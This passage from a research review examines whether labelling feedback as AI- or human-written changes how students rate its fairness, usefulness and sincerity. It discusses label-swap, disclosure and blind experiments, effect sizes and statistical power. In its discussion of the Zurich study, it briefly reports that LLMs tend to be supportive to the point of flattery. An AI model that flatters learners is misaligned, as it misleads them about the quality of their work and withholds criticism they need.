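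The descriptions can't explain the gap in expertise scores, which was large among students who saw no description (d = 0.94) and small and unreliable among those who did (d = 0.28). But they may well explain why the fairness gap closed. The educator's fairness score was the same with or without a description, while the LLM's was 1.18 points higher with one, a little over half a standard deviation. Students already know roughly what an educator is, so they may learn little from a few lines about expertise. They could learn a good deal from lines about how an LLM performs, or could simply take those lines as a recommendation.

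The two descriptions differed in content, so it is unclear from this experiment whether students responded to the explanation of the system or to the suggestion that it was competent. The second possibility is made more plausible by Mertens's experiment, in which explaining how an LLM produces its output did not improve teachers' ratings. A study could test the two separately by giving one group an explanation of how the system works and another group evidence of how well it works.

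The fairness result calls for some caution. Fairness was one of five ratings, and the author made no reliable difference to the ratings overall. Only 169 of the 462 students who started the study finished it, and the LLM screens may have put off different kinds of students than the educator screens did. That would mean the groups were no longer comparable by the end, and those who finished in the educator groups did report somewhat more experience with AI feedback. The two screens also looked different, so students may have reacted partly to the look of a chatbot.

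### Ratings without a label

The most detailed blind comparison, *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, 2025), took place in a lecture course on education at the University of Zurich. Ninety bachelor's students wrote a graded assignment about a fictional school evaluation, received feedback from a randomly assigned source (a teacher, a fellow student or GPT-4), and had a week to revise their work.

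The researchers tried to make the three kinds of feedback as similar as possible. All feedback used the same template, with marks on the same nine criteria, comments on at least three of them and a final paragraph of 120 to 200 words. GPT-4 had access to the course slides, readings and marking criteria. Everyone received their feedback seven days after submitting, so that students couldn't identify the LLM by its speed. Every student also reviewed someone else's assignment beforehand, because students can learn from writing feedback and otherwise only the peer group would have had that benefit. Students knew that their feedback would come from one of the three sources, but not which.

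On the ten-point Feedback Perceptions Questionnaire, students rated teacher feedback as the least fair, at an average of 6.69, compared with 8.07 for peer feedback (d = 0.56) and 8.49 for LLM feedback (d = 0.68). Usefulness ratings did not differ reliably. Acceptance scores were 9.08 for peer feedback and 7.60 for teacher feedback. In their summary, Weidlich and colleagues write that students also found teacher feedback harder to accept than LLM feedback, but that difference was not statistically significant. Students were more willing to improve their work after peer feedback than after teacher or LLM feedback.

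The feedback had no label, so a label can't explain these differences. Weidlich and colleagues suggest that the teachers' comments may have sounded more judgemental, and that LLMs tend to be supportive to the point of flattery. Students with more positive attitudes to feedback, and those with better habits of using it, did not find the teachers' comments less fair than the other comments, which fits the idea that some students took blunt criticism badly. But students could still guess who wrote the feedback, and a student who recognised a teacher's manner may have reacted to the teacher's authority as well as to the words.

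After allowing for the quality of the first draft, revisions by students with teacher feedback scored 3.04 out of 4 for argumentation, against 2.59 for those with LLM feedback, a large difference (d = 0.82). The teacher group also did better on formal matters such as references and errors, scoring 4.64 out of 6 against 4.17. The groups did not differ reliably in content. Students rated the teacher feedback as less fair even though it improved their arguments more. Most had finished revising before they gave their ratings, so they had already had a chance to use the comments.

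This supports the view that students respond to the message, but not that they respond to the kind of quality that matters most to a teacher. It also weakens the idea that a student can easily tell from an essay and a comment what will help. Students may be able to check whether a paragraph repeats itself but still misjudge whether comments will improve their reasoning.

Weidlich and colleagues found no difference in usefulness, whereas earlier researchers had found a preference for human feedback. They think the likely reason is that their own students didn't know who had written the feedback. One of the earlier studies they cite is *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback*, by Er and colleagues, which took place in a programming course. Weidlich's team says the students in that course knew the source, but Vu and colleagues say they didn't. If Vu's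 description is right, blinding can't explain why the two studies differ. The feedback itself might explain it, because Weidlich's team gave GPT-4 extensive course materials and made every author follow one template. Their study also had only about 30 students in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference in usefulness.

A smaller blind comparison found little difference of any kind. In *Feedback on Feedback*, Rüdian, Podelo and colleagues (2025) studied 32 students in a German seminar for future primary-school teachers. The students wrote about a short poem and reflected on how it changed their view of German grammar. Half received comments from their teacher and half from Llama 3, an openly available LLM. The researchers had given Llama 3 ten earlier student texts with the teacher's comments so that it would imitate the teacher's tone. Students then described in their own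 words how helpful the feedback was.

Thirteen of the 16 students with teacher feedback called it helpful, compared with ten of the 16 with LLM feedback. Chance could easily produce that difference in groups this small. Seven in each group found the feedback motivating. The one clear difference was that five students complained that the LLM had repeated or rephrased their own text, while nobody said this of the teacher. Of the 22 students who guessed who wrote their feedback, 13 were right, so recognizing the author could not have led most of those with LLM feedback to rate it lower.

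Rüdian and colleagues then asked all 32 students to assume that a machine had generated their feedback. Twenty said this would make it less valuable to them, and 14 mentioned a lack of interest or appreciation from the teacher. The researchers see a contradiction between these answers and the similar opinions students gave when they didn't know the source. But the question, "How does this information change your perception of the feedback?", was leading because it assumed a change. Students may also mispredict their reactions, so these answers are weaker evidence than ratings from students who have actually learned the source.

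The largest of the three comparisons involved 238 students at the University of Padua, who worked in 47 groups on teaching projects. In *Artificial intelligence and feedback in university education*, Grion, Doria and colleagues (2026) randomly gave each group feedback from a pair of experienced instructors, from OpenAI's o4-mini model or from DeepSeek's R1 model. The researchers state that the students never knew the source.

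Two hundred students completed a questionnaire about the feedback. On a five-point scale, their sense of having mastered the task averaged 4.14 with the instructors' feedback, 4.17 with o4-mini's and 4.22 with DeepSeek's. Positive emotions were also similar (3.99, 4.20 and 4.21), and at least 94 percent of the students in every condition were satisfied. None of the differences was statistically significant. The questionnaire did not cover fairness or acceptance, so its results are not evidence for or against the fairness gap in Zurich.

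Project scores rose from an average of 23.8 to 27.7 out of 30, again with no reliable difference between sources. Grion and colleagues also tested whether the scores were equivalent, which they defined as within one point of each other. Scores with feedback from o4-mini were equivalent to those with feedback from instructors. Scores with DeepSeek's feedback narrowly missed the threshold, because their advantage over the instructors' might have been slightly more than a point. But 91 percent of groups finished with 27 points or more, which left little room for better feedback to raise scores further.

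Grion and colleagues conclude that the teaching around feedback matters more than its source. Their students helped draw up the marking criteria and studied a model project before getting feedback, and the LLMs received the same criteria. Such preparation could make students better at judging comments and less dependent on the author's name. The experiment can't show this, because all the groups had the same preparation and none had a label.

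The results of these comparisons are also dated, because newer systems have overtaken the models they used (GPT-4, Llama 3, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1). A better model could remove the repetition that Rüdian's students disliked, but better writing might not change any low opinion students have of AI as an author.

### Why the pooled figures can't settle the argument

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate, which can help when individual studies are small. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies with 4,813 students and expressed the differences between AI and human feedback as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Positive values favour AI feedback.

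Twelve of the studies measured students' opinions of the feedback. The pooled difference was −0.20, a small preference for human feedback, but the confidence interval ran from −0.67 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong preference for human feedback to a slight preference for AI feedback.

The pooled difference in performance after feedback was 0.25 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about the average, from −0.11 to 0.60. The prediction interval, the range where a new study's result would probably fall, was much wider, from −0.87 to 1.37. At the low end, students with AI feedback would do far worse than students with human feedback, and at the high end they would do far better. In the studies that measured improvement from before the feedback to after it, the average was 0.36 and the prediction interval ran from −2.21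 to 2.93. Because the results vary so much, the average is of little use for predicting what would happen in any particular classroom.

Of the 41 studies, 20 used rule-based tools, such as grammar checkers, and only five used generative AI, because Kaliisa and colleagues searched for studies in January 2024. Thirty-three concerned language and writing. Human feedback could come from a teacher or from another student. "Perception" covered ratings of usefulness, clarity, relevance and trust, so it mixed opinions of the message with opinions of its author, a distinction on which the two views disagree.

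Even a meta-analysis of recent LLMs with uniform ratings would face a further problem. When students know who wrote real feedback, two things separate the AI's comments from the human's, the wording and the label. If the two effects simply add up, then

$$\text{difference in ratings} = \text{effect of the wording} + \text{effect of the label}$$

A pooled difference of −0.20 could mean that students liked the AI's wording slightly less and ignored the label. It could also mean that they preferred the AI's wording by 0.30 and that the label lowered their ratings by 0.50. More studies of the same kind would make the pooled difference more precise but would not separate the effect of the wording from that of the label. If some students did not know the source, as in a blind comparison, their results contain no label effect, and averaging them with the rest makes the pooled difference even harder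 to interpret.

### The reply from the distrust view

The main reply to the blind comparisons is that all of them are compatible with learners distrusting AI. Similar ratings from students who don't know the source show that they don't consider the AI's comments worse. If ratings of those comments then fall once students learn who wrote them, as Nazaretsky and colleagues found, poor wording can't be the reason. Weidlich and colleagues themselves cite that fall as grounds for hiding the source from their students.

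This reply is correct even if the ratings were unequal at the start, because the effect of the wording cancels out when researchers subtract one rating gap from the other. Blind comparisons have no labels, so they can't show that labels don't matter.

The reply does not weaken the narrower claim that the message matters *more*. In Zhang's experiment, disclosure reduced the AI's 0.95-point lead over the teaching assistant on usefulness by only 0.17 points, and its 0.92-point lead on genuineness by 0.57. On these figures, the message has a larger effect than the label on both ratings, but the difference is much smaller for genuineness, which concerns the author's sincerity.

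Whether the wording or the label has more influence also depends on how much the messages differ. Zhang's students saw a large difference between the AI's comments and the teaching assistants', so the wording had a lot of influence. In Padua, experienced instructors and two LLMs worked from the same criteria, and students could hardly tell their feedback apart. If those students had been told who wrote each message, even a small effect of the label might have outweighed the effect of the wording. The more closely AI feedback matches a good teacher's, the more any difference in ratings will come from the label rather than the wording.

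## The view that the label shows whether a person took trouble over the work

On this view, an AI label lowers ratings because students take it as a sign that perhaps nobody took any trouble over their work. A student who believes that an LLM comments on essays as accurately as a teacher does may still care which of them wrote the comments. An LLM can comment on an essay without anyone having read it, but a teacher has to read it first. Since most teachers are short of time, a teacher who does so gives the student reason to think the work deserved attention.

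Students in several experiments rated AI authors lower on goodwill more consistently than on expertise. This result is hard to explain with the expertise heuristic, but it is what one would expect if students miss a person's effort rather than a person's knowledge. Some of Rüdian's students also complained that machine-written feedback would show a lack of interest from their teacher, which fits the same view.

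Thomas Corbin, Gene Flenady and Joanna Tai give a philosophical version of this view in *Why We Still Need Teachers*, a post on the blog of HERDSA, an Australasian higher education society. They draw on the philosophers Axel Honneth and Robert Brandom to argue that good feedback depends on recognition, in which teacher and student acknowledge each other's agency, vulnerability and humanity. They say an AI can't acknowledge a student's effort in this sense because it can't make an effort itself. They call its feedback "extra-recognitive" and think it works well for repeated practice, quick corrections and technical help. Their argument is about what feedback is worth, so it leaves open whether students notice the difference. Some students may feel recognised by a chatbot, or may not feel recognised by a teacher who gives the whole class the same three comments.

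It is less obvious why a lack of effort should lower ratings of usefulness. A suggestion to move the main claim to the first paragraph improves the essay just as much if it took no effort to make. Perhaps students treat effort as a clue to quality, since someone who spent twenty minutes on an essay has probably noticed more in it than someone who skimmed it. But students who reason this way doubt the quality of the AI's comments, so this explanation is close to the distrust view. Alternatively, students who think a person took trouble over their work may feel encouraged, or feel obliged to read the comments carefully, and so get more out of the same comments. Only this second explanation implies that AI feedback would be less useful to students who don't doubt its quality.

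### An experiment on perceived investment

*Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, a 2026 preprint, reports a label-swap experiment with 282 American college students recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The label credited the feedback to either an AI system or a human instructor. Students who saw the human label thought the author had invested more in the feedback. They also rated it as more personally relevant, more useful and easier to act on. The label made no significant difference to how judged they felt or how much they engaged with the revision task.

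The researchers then tested whether perceived investment could account for the gaps in usefulness and actionability. They used a mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a label into a part that runs through some third thing and a part that doesn't:

$$\text{gap in usefulness} = (a \times b) + \text{remainder}$$

Here *a* is how much the human label raises perceived investment, and *b* is how much higher usefulness ratings are, among students with the same label, for each extra point of perceived investment. In an invented example, the human label raises perceived investment by 1 point and usefulness ratings by 0.5 points, and each extra point of investment goes with usefulness ratings 0.4 points higher. Investment then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 points, leaving 0.1 for other explanations.

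Perceived investment explained the gaps in both usefulness and actionability, while beliefs about AI's competence did not. This view predicts that pattern, but a mediation analysis can't prove that learners perceived investment before they formed a good opinion of the comments.

The result about competence is weaker evidence if students were rating AI in general. Random assignment should make high and low opinions of AI about equally common under both labels, so differences in those opinions shouldn't explain a gap between the groups. Researchers could test the distrust view better by asking students how competent they thought the author of this particular message was, or by checking whether the gap was wider among students who think AI is incompetent.

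The lack of a difference in revision also calls for some caution, because the experiment would probably have missed an effect much smaller than a third of a standard deviation. If the two groups were about equal in size, each had about 140 students, which is enough to detect a difference of a third of a standard deviation about four times in five.

### One tutor under two names

Vu and colleagues tested the effect of a label in conversation, where students can see a tutor respond to what they have just written. Their 27 participants were taking introductory programming courses. Each had two text-chat sessions of about half an hour, in which they read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what the code did. The students believed one tutor was a person and the other a new AI system, but the same researcher, who had taught college courses, played both and followed the same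 guidelines for hints, praise and corrections. To explain why the "AI" took as long as a person to answer, the team said they had slowed it down to give students time to reflect.

For the first ten students, the tutor knew whether to play a human or an AI, and might have been unintentionally warmer when playing the human. The team then hid the label from the tutor as well, and found no significant change in how often the tutor used supportive or informal language.

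After each session, students filled in a questionnaire based on self-determination theory, which holds that people need a sense of autonomy, of competence and of relatedness, meaning connection with others. These were the median scores:

| Scale (maximum score) | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness (24) | 19 | 16 | .038 |
| Support for autonomy (36) | 29 | 27 | .079 |
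| Competence (12) | 10 | 10 | .805 |
| Enjoyment (12) | 11 | 10 | .048 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the label had no effect. Running four tests makes a chance difference more likely, so Vu and colleagues required a p-value below .0125 instead of the usual .05. None of the four differences met that standard, so the scores alone don't establish that the label mattered. The largest difference, however, was in relatedness, and it was widest for the statements "I really liked the tutor" and "The tutor cares about me".

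The interviews fit the same pattern. Eleven students questioned whether an AI could offer real connection or care. One preferred a person who "has got my back" to a bot "simulating" the same support. Another objected to the AI tutor's "haha" because the tutor wasn't actually laughing, though a person had typed the word. The students had few such complaints about the teaching. Twenty had a good overall impression of the AI tutor and 19 of the human one, and 13 said the two tutors' feedback was similar. Three students found the human's feedback more personalised, and none found the AI's more personalised. Three is a small number, but the result resembles the higher ratings of personal relevance in the investment experiment.

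Vu and colleagues found no sign that students judged an AI tutor's mistakes more harshly than a human tutor's, whereas Dietvorst's forecasters lost faith in a model faster than in a person. Students reported five mistakes by each tutor, such as marking a right answer wrong. A mistake lowered their opinion of the tutor that made it, but they usually excused it. One student attributed the AI's error to a poor memory, and another said of the human's, "We humans make mistakes." Ten mistakes are too few to rule out a difference.

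A person's attention also had drawbacks. Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the human tutor. One worried about burdening the human tutor with "a barrage of questions" and was happier to send the AI several messages at once. That student treated a person's time as scarce, as this view supposes, but this made the student reluctant to ask for it. Knowing that a person was there gave another student a reason to try harder.

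The human label could also raise expectations that the tutor failed to meet. One student greeted the supposed human with "I'm ready for my first problem o captain my captain" and got a scripted reply. The student found this frustrating, but said it was less frustrating when they thought of the tutor as an AI. If people expect a person to take more trouble than a machine, they may be more disappointed by a person who seems not to bother than by a machine.

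The experiment has weaknesses beyond its size. Vu and colleagues did not check whether students believed the labels, and several students said the human tutor sounded like an AI, which may have narrowed the differences. Nine students thought one session might have gone better than the other because of the problems they were set. The researcher who played both tutors also analysed the interviews, so the interpretation of what students said about care was not independent.

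### Comfort from a person and comfort from an AI

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies of emotional support with 6,282 participants, who described an emotional experience and received a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but each was labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Participants rated the human-labelled replies as more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The effect held for replies of different lengths, after different delays and with different LLMs. Participants who suspected, without being prompted, that the human replying to them had used AI also found the reply less empathic.

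In the first of these studies, the supposed human was another participant, so belief in the author's expertise is unlikely to explain the result. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated that study with 272 people and a newer model. Empathy ratings averaged 9.2 out of 10 with the human label and 8.5 with the AI label, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. Zhao did not find a reliable effect of suspecting that the human had used AI, though the smaller sample made such an effect harder to detect.

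The gap between the two labels depended on the kind of reply. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, an account of the research from one of the institutions involved, describes a study in which an AI wrote three kinds of reply. Some showed understanding of the person's feelings, some shared those feelings, and some expressed concern and a wish to help. People rated the replies that showed understanding almost the same under either label, but rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they thought a human had written them. In Zhao's replication, the gap was also smaller for understanding than for shared feeling or concern.

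Rubin's team also let people choose between an immediate reply from an AI and waiting for a human. Many chose to wait, and some did so just to have a human read their story, even though they would get no reply. The quality of the wording can't explain that last choice, so these people seem to have valued being read by a human.

Better wording can offset some of the negative effect of an AI label. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied who wrote a message separately from who the recipient believed wrote it. Messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that, in the same experiment, people felt equally heard by the AI and the humans when the labels were accurate, so the benefit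 of the AI's wording and the harm from its label roughly cancelled out.

Feedback on an essay serves a different purpose from comfort. Someone who describes a painful experience often wants another person to feel something about it, and an AI label removes that possibility. A student with a draft also wants to know what is wrong with it, and a correct answer is useful whether or not its source cares. In a follow-up by Yin and colleagues, independent raters found that the AI gave emotional support while avoiding too many practical suggestions. Such suggestions may do less to make people feel heard, but giving them is the main purpose of essay feedback.

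A correction is therefore more like the replies that showed only understanding, where the label hardly mattered, while praise and encouragement are more like the replies that expressed concern. If this comparison holds, an AI label should lower students' opinion of "I can see how hard you worked on this" more than their opinion of "this sentence has no verb". Zhang's results fit that prediction, because disclosure lowered the genuineness ratings of AI comments much more than their usefulness ratings. The investment experiment fits it less well, because students there also found the AI-labelled message less useful. Researchers could test the prediction by labelling corrections and encouragement separately and asking students to rate each.

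### How much of the work the person did

If people respond to the trouble someone took, their reactions should also depend on how much of the work that person did. Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, tested this with 192 Hungarian employees. All read the same excerpt from a performance review and were asked to imagine that it came from their supervisor. The excerpt praised them for meeting deadlines and advised them to pay more attention to communication. The researchers randomly gave each employee one of four accounts of how the supervisor had produced it.

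| Reaction | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI polished it | AI wrote it, supervisor approved it | AI wrote it, supervisor sent it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the relationship (1 to 7) | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
| Likelihood of asking the supervisor for help (1 to 7) | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Intention to correct the mistake (1 to 7) | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
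| Closeness to the source (1 to 5) | 2.89 | 2.54 | 2.15 | 1.67 |

The averages fall steadily as the supervisor does less, though some of the drops are too small to rely on, including the one from a purely human text to one that an AI had polished. In the last step, an AI wrote the text in both cases, and the difference is whether the supervisor reviewed and approved it. Approval reliably improved the relationship, the likelihood of asking for help and the sense of closeness. The intention to correct the mistake was higher on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

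These results fit the idea that people want someone to have taken trouble over the feedback, but they don't rule out distrust of AI. A supervisor who checks a text may also catch the AI's errors, so approval could reassure employees about accuracy as well as show them attention. The final account also portrays the manager unflatteringly, so employees may have been reacting to a boss who doesn't do the job. General fear of AI does not seem to explain the results, since employees' anxiety about AI was related only to how much they expected to brood on the feedback. Only 64 percent correctly identified how the supervisor had produced the feedback, and the differences were generally larger among those who did. Marót and colleagues did not ask about fairness or usefulness.

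Teachers seem to expect similar reactions from students. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reports that two teachers expected students to discount feedback if AI was involved, and a third described discounting feedback that the teacher had not read. It also notes that a bare AI label hides the teacher's work in reviewing the comments. A student who sees "written by AI" can't tell whether the teacher checked the draft, and may assume that the teacher didn't. Some of the penalty that experiments find for AI labels could therefore come from this missing information.

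### A stranger's attention and a known teacher's

Most of this evidence comes from short encounters with strangers. The students on Prolific were not taking a course with their "human instructor", Vu's students met their tutor for one session, and Marót's employees only imagined a supervisor. These experiments could therefore overestimate or underestimate the value of attention from a teacher whom students have known for a year.

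Experiments with strangers on Prolific may underestimate how much effort matters when feedback comes from a known teacher. Such a teacher has perhaps read the student's earlier essays, will see the student again next week and can notice whether the work has improved. The teacher's effort could therefore mean much more to the student than a stranger's, and its absence could hurt more. Students may also feel that their own teacher, unlike a stranger on Prolific, owes them a careful reading, and may take an AI label as a sign that the teacher has neglected them. The supervisor in Marót's experiment had that kind of duty, and handing the whole job to an AI lowered the relationship rating by almost 1.5 points on a seven-point scale.

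On the other hand, "a human instructor" with no name or history may suggest a more attentive reader than most students have. Students know that some teachers mark forty essays in an evening. When Zhang's students learned that a teaching assistant on their own course had written one set of comments, they rated it only slightly more genuine than before. They had already thought less of those comments than of the others, and a human label may add little to comments that show few signs of effort.

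Knowing a teacher can also make the teacher's attention unwelcome. If some of Vu's students felt pressure from a tutor they would never meet again, students may feel more pressure from someone who grades them. Lipnevich and Smith's students took a disappointing grade personally when they believed the instructor had given it. Students who dread a teacher's opinion may welcome comments from an AI because those comments don't convey one.

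A course could measure how much students value having a teacher they know read their work, without deceiving anyone. An LLM would draft comments on every essay, and the teacher would read a randomly chosen half of the essays, with their comments, but change nothing. Students would then learn whether the teacher had read theirs. Since an AI would have written all the comments, any gap in ratings between the two groups would come from the teacher's reading, though part of it might be relief that somebody had checked for mistakes.

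## How large and how consistent the effect is

If the distrust view is right, an AI label should lower both trust and ratings of the comments. If the second view is right, it should mainly lower trust, and if the third is right, it should mainly lower ratings of care or sincerity.

Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, tested the effect of labelling the source of feedback on people's own work. They recruited 150 adults through Prolific for a beginners' tutorial on drawing pictures with computer code, and analysed the results of the 148 who submitted any. Claude Sonnet 4 commented on everyone's code, but a third of the participants read that a human teaching assistant had written the comments. The comments varied with each person's code, and only the model and its instructions stayed the same.

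The table compares this experiment with the other main studies. "Lower" means people gave lower ratings when they believed an AI was the author, and "none clear" means chance could explain the difference. A dash marks a rating the researchers did not measure. A question mark means the detail is missing from both the study's abstract and other papers' accounts of it.

| Study | Design | Who rated | Work commented on | Fairness | Usefulness | Acceptance | Trust in the author |
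|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipnevich and Smith | Label swap (older software, wording also differed) | 464 US students | Own essay | – | Lower, d = 0.46 | – | – |
| Abendschein and colleagues | Label swap | 155 students | A paragraph shown to them | ? | ? | ? | Lower |
| *Embracing LLM Feedback* | Label swap, with or without a description of the author | 169 trainee teachers | Another learner's text | Lower, d = 0.53, without a description; none clear with one | None clear | None clear | Direction uncertain |
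| Brummernhenrich and colleagues | Label swap | 284 students | Another student's work | ? | ? | ? | Lower (benevolence) |
| *Quality counts?* | Label swap, with good and poor messages | 173 students | ? | ? | ? | ? | Lower |
| Mertens and colleagues | Label swap | Teachers | ? | Lower | Lower | ? | Lower |
| *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* | Label swap | 282 US students | ? | ? | Lower | ? | ? |
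| Yu | Label swap | 52 learners of Chinese | A stranger's essay | – | None clear, d = 0.15 | – | – |
| Morris and Maes | Label swap (same model, different comments) | 148 adults | Own code | – | None clear, d about 0.34 | – | – |
| Nazaretsky and colleagues | Disclosure | 472 students | Own coursework | ? | Overall rating fell | ? | Lower |
| *GenAI or Teacher?* | Disclosure | 73 students | ? | ? | Overall rating fell | ? | ? |
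| Zhang and colleagues | Disclosure | 82 students | Own coursework | None clear (one word of three on a wider scale) | None clear | – | Lower, d = 1.07 |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | Guessed source | 273 trainee teachers | A prepared learning goal | Lower, 0.6 standard deviations | Lower, 0.7 | Lower, 0.6 | – |
| Weidlich and colleagues | Blind comparison | 90 students | Own assignment | AI higher than teacher, d = 0.68 | None clear | None clear | ? |

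### Ratings of the author and ratings of the comments

The most consistent effect is lower trust in the feedback's author. In all six of these studies with a clear result, people trusted the AI less, though in some this applied only to its goodwill. The result in *Embracing LLM Feedback* is unclear because a high score could mean either trust or distrust. The article also reports the same interaction, 1.24, for fairness and for expertise, although its averages for expertise imply −0.84. Its trust results can't count as evidence either way until someone rechecks them against the data.

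The results for usefulness are weaker. Of the five experiments that randomly assigned labels to learners and report on usefulness, two found a clear drop under the AI label and three did not. The drop was d = 0.46 in Lipnevich and Smith and d = 0.15 in Yu. In Morris and Maes, average helpfulness was 4.44 out of 5 among people who believed the assistant was human and 4.21 among those who waited equally long for comments labelled as AI. The p-value of .155 implies a d of about 0.34. The abstract of *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment* doesn't give the size of the drop. But with about 141 students under each label, a plain comparison of the two groups reaches statistical significance only at a d of about 0.23, so the drop was probably at least that large.

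A modest true effect on usefulness, with a d between 0.15 and 0.5, would fit all of these figures. Yu's usefulness ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, so a d of 0.3 would mean a drop of about a fifth of a point.

There is very little direct evidence on fairness and acceptance. *Embracing LLM Feedback* is the only label swap in the table with a reported result for learners on either. It found no clear difference in acceptance, and a drop in fairness only when students had no description of the author. The study compared five ratings of the feedback and three of its author, and with eight comparisons the chance of at least one false alarm is up to about one in three. The claim that learners find AI feedback less fair therefore depends heavily on one result from about 85 trainee teachers, on a drop in fairness that Mertens and colleagues found among teachers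 rather than learners, and on the guesses in Jacobsen's study.

Poor measurement is unlikely to explain why acceptance did not drop. The early version of the acceptance scale was unreliable, but the scale's internal consistency was at least 0.83 in *Embracing LLM Feedback* and 0.86 in Jacobsen's study.

Disclosing that an AI wrote feedback probably lowers trust more than perceived usefulness, but Zhang's experiment doesn't establish how much more. Students rated the feedback providers' credibility only once, after learning who they were, so the 0.90-point gap is a difference between the AI and a teaching assistant. The 0.09-point fall in usefulness is a change in ratings of the same AI comments. Without an earlier credibility rating, nobody knows how much disclosure changed the gap, so these figures are not evidence that the label affects trust about ten times as much as usefulness.

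Ratings of genuineness give a fairer comparison because Zhang's students made them both before and after disclosure. These ratings fell by 0.44 points, roughly half a standard deviation if they varied about as much as the credibility ratings. The Lausanne group found the same pattern, but the two studies share a researcher and a procedure, so it would be useful for another team to check the result by swapping the labels.

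On Yu's seven scales, the largest difference in favour of the teacher label was in accuracy (d = 0.46), followed by interest (0.31). The labels made almost no difference to coverage (0.10) or elaboration (0.04). Students can see how much a set of comments covers and how fully it explains things, but a learner of Chinese may have to trust that a correction is right. This fits the second view's prediction about comments that are hard to check. With only 52 students, though, the differences between the scales could easily be due to chance.

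According to Yu's abstract, students rated the teacher-labelled comments more favourably on every dimension, but in the results, students who saw the AI label were slightly keener to get more feedback of the same kind (4.44 against 4.28).

### What a small study can detect

Suppose that an AI label really does lower ratings by 0.3 standard deviations. Whether an experiment detects this depends mostly on how many people take part, because the average of a small group shifts a good deal with who happens to be in it. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists, using the conventional 5 percent threshold for significance. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

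$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Because d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people. For a d of 0.3, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.09, or about 175 people per group. For a d of 0.8, it gives 25. An exact calculation for small groups gives 26, the number Yu had under each label.

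| True effect (d) | People needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 26 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 | 11% |
| 0.3 | about 175 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 26 | 81% |

Yu calculated in advance that 50 students would be enough, but that is true only if the effect is large. If the true effect on usefulness is a d of 0.3, an experiment of this size will fail to detect it about four times in five. Yu found a d of 0.15 for usefulness, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.7, so the data are consistent with a moderate preference for the AI label, no preference, or a fairly strong preference for the teacher label.

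A non-significant result in such a study doesn't show that students were unbiased. It also doesn't support Yu's conclusion that the findings "provide empirical evidence of a psychological bias against AI-generated feedback", which relies on the direction of differences that chance could have produced. Most of the scales differ in the same direction, but this adds little evidence because the same 52 students filled in all of them. If the teacher group happened to include a few more generous raters, they would have raised several averages together.

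When a small study does produce a significant result, it tends to overstate the effect. With 26 people per group, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.56 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3, any significant result in the same direction from a study of that size will be nearly double the true effect or more. The fairness result in *Embracing LLM Feedback* has this problem to a lesser degree. With roughly 42 students in each condition, only a d above about 0.43 could have been significant, so the reported 0.53 may well be too high.

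The comparison of helpfulness in Morris and Maes's experiment had 49 people in one group and 27 in the other. It could reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.67, but had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the d of 0.34 that their figures imply.

Disclosure experiments need fewer people because they compare each student's second rating with that student's first, which removes much of the variation between generous and harsh raters. When planning their experiment, Zhang and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.5 between repeated ratings. With that correlation, a sample of 82 students has an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about 0.3 standard deviations. If usefulness ratings also varied about as much as credibility ratings did, the true change in the usefulness of AI comments was probably between a fall of 0.27 points and a rise of 0.09. This range rules out a large fall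 but not the modest effect that the label swaps suggest, so the two sets of results may be compatible.

No meta-analysis of the label-swap experiments seems to have appeared yet. The closest, by Kaliisa and colleagues, can't separate the effect of the label from that of the wording. Nobody seems to have repeated a label-swap experiment on feedback with the same materials and a larger sample either, although Zhao did repeat an experiment on emotional support.

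### What each design leaves open

Students in a disclosure experiment may lower their second rating because they think the researchers expect it. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) gives some reason to worry less about this. Researchers told some of the 2,254 Prolific participants what each experiment was meant to show. This changed what participants believed about the hypothesis, but the paper found no evidence that it changed how they divided money, judged a moral dilemma or felt about a group.

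But those participants were strangers answering online. Zhang's students were recruited in their own practical classes, could earn course credit and had just given a first rating that they could deliberately revise. A control group would settle the question more directly. Half the students would rate the comments twice without learning the source, and the researchers would compare their second ratings with those of the students who were told.

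There are also fewer independent disclosure experiments than papers about them. The Lausanne group's 2025 article and its 2026 comparison with expert ratings both report 472 students and a consistent effect across levels, genders and fields, so they probably describe the same students. The group's 2024 conference paper, with 457 students, may overlap with them. Counting the three papers as separate confirmations would overstate how well established the effect is.

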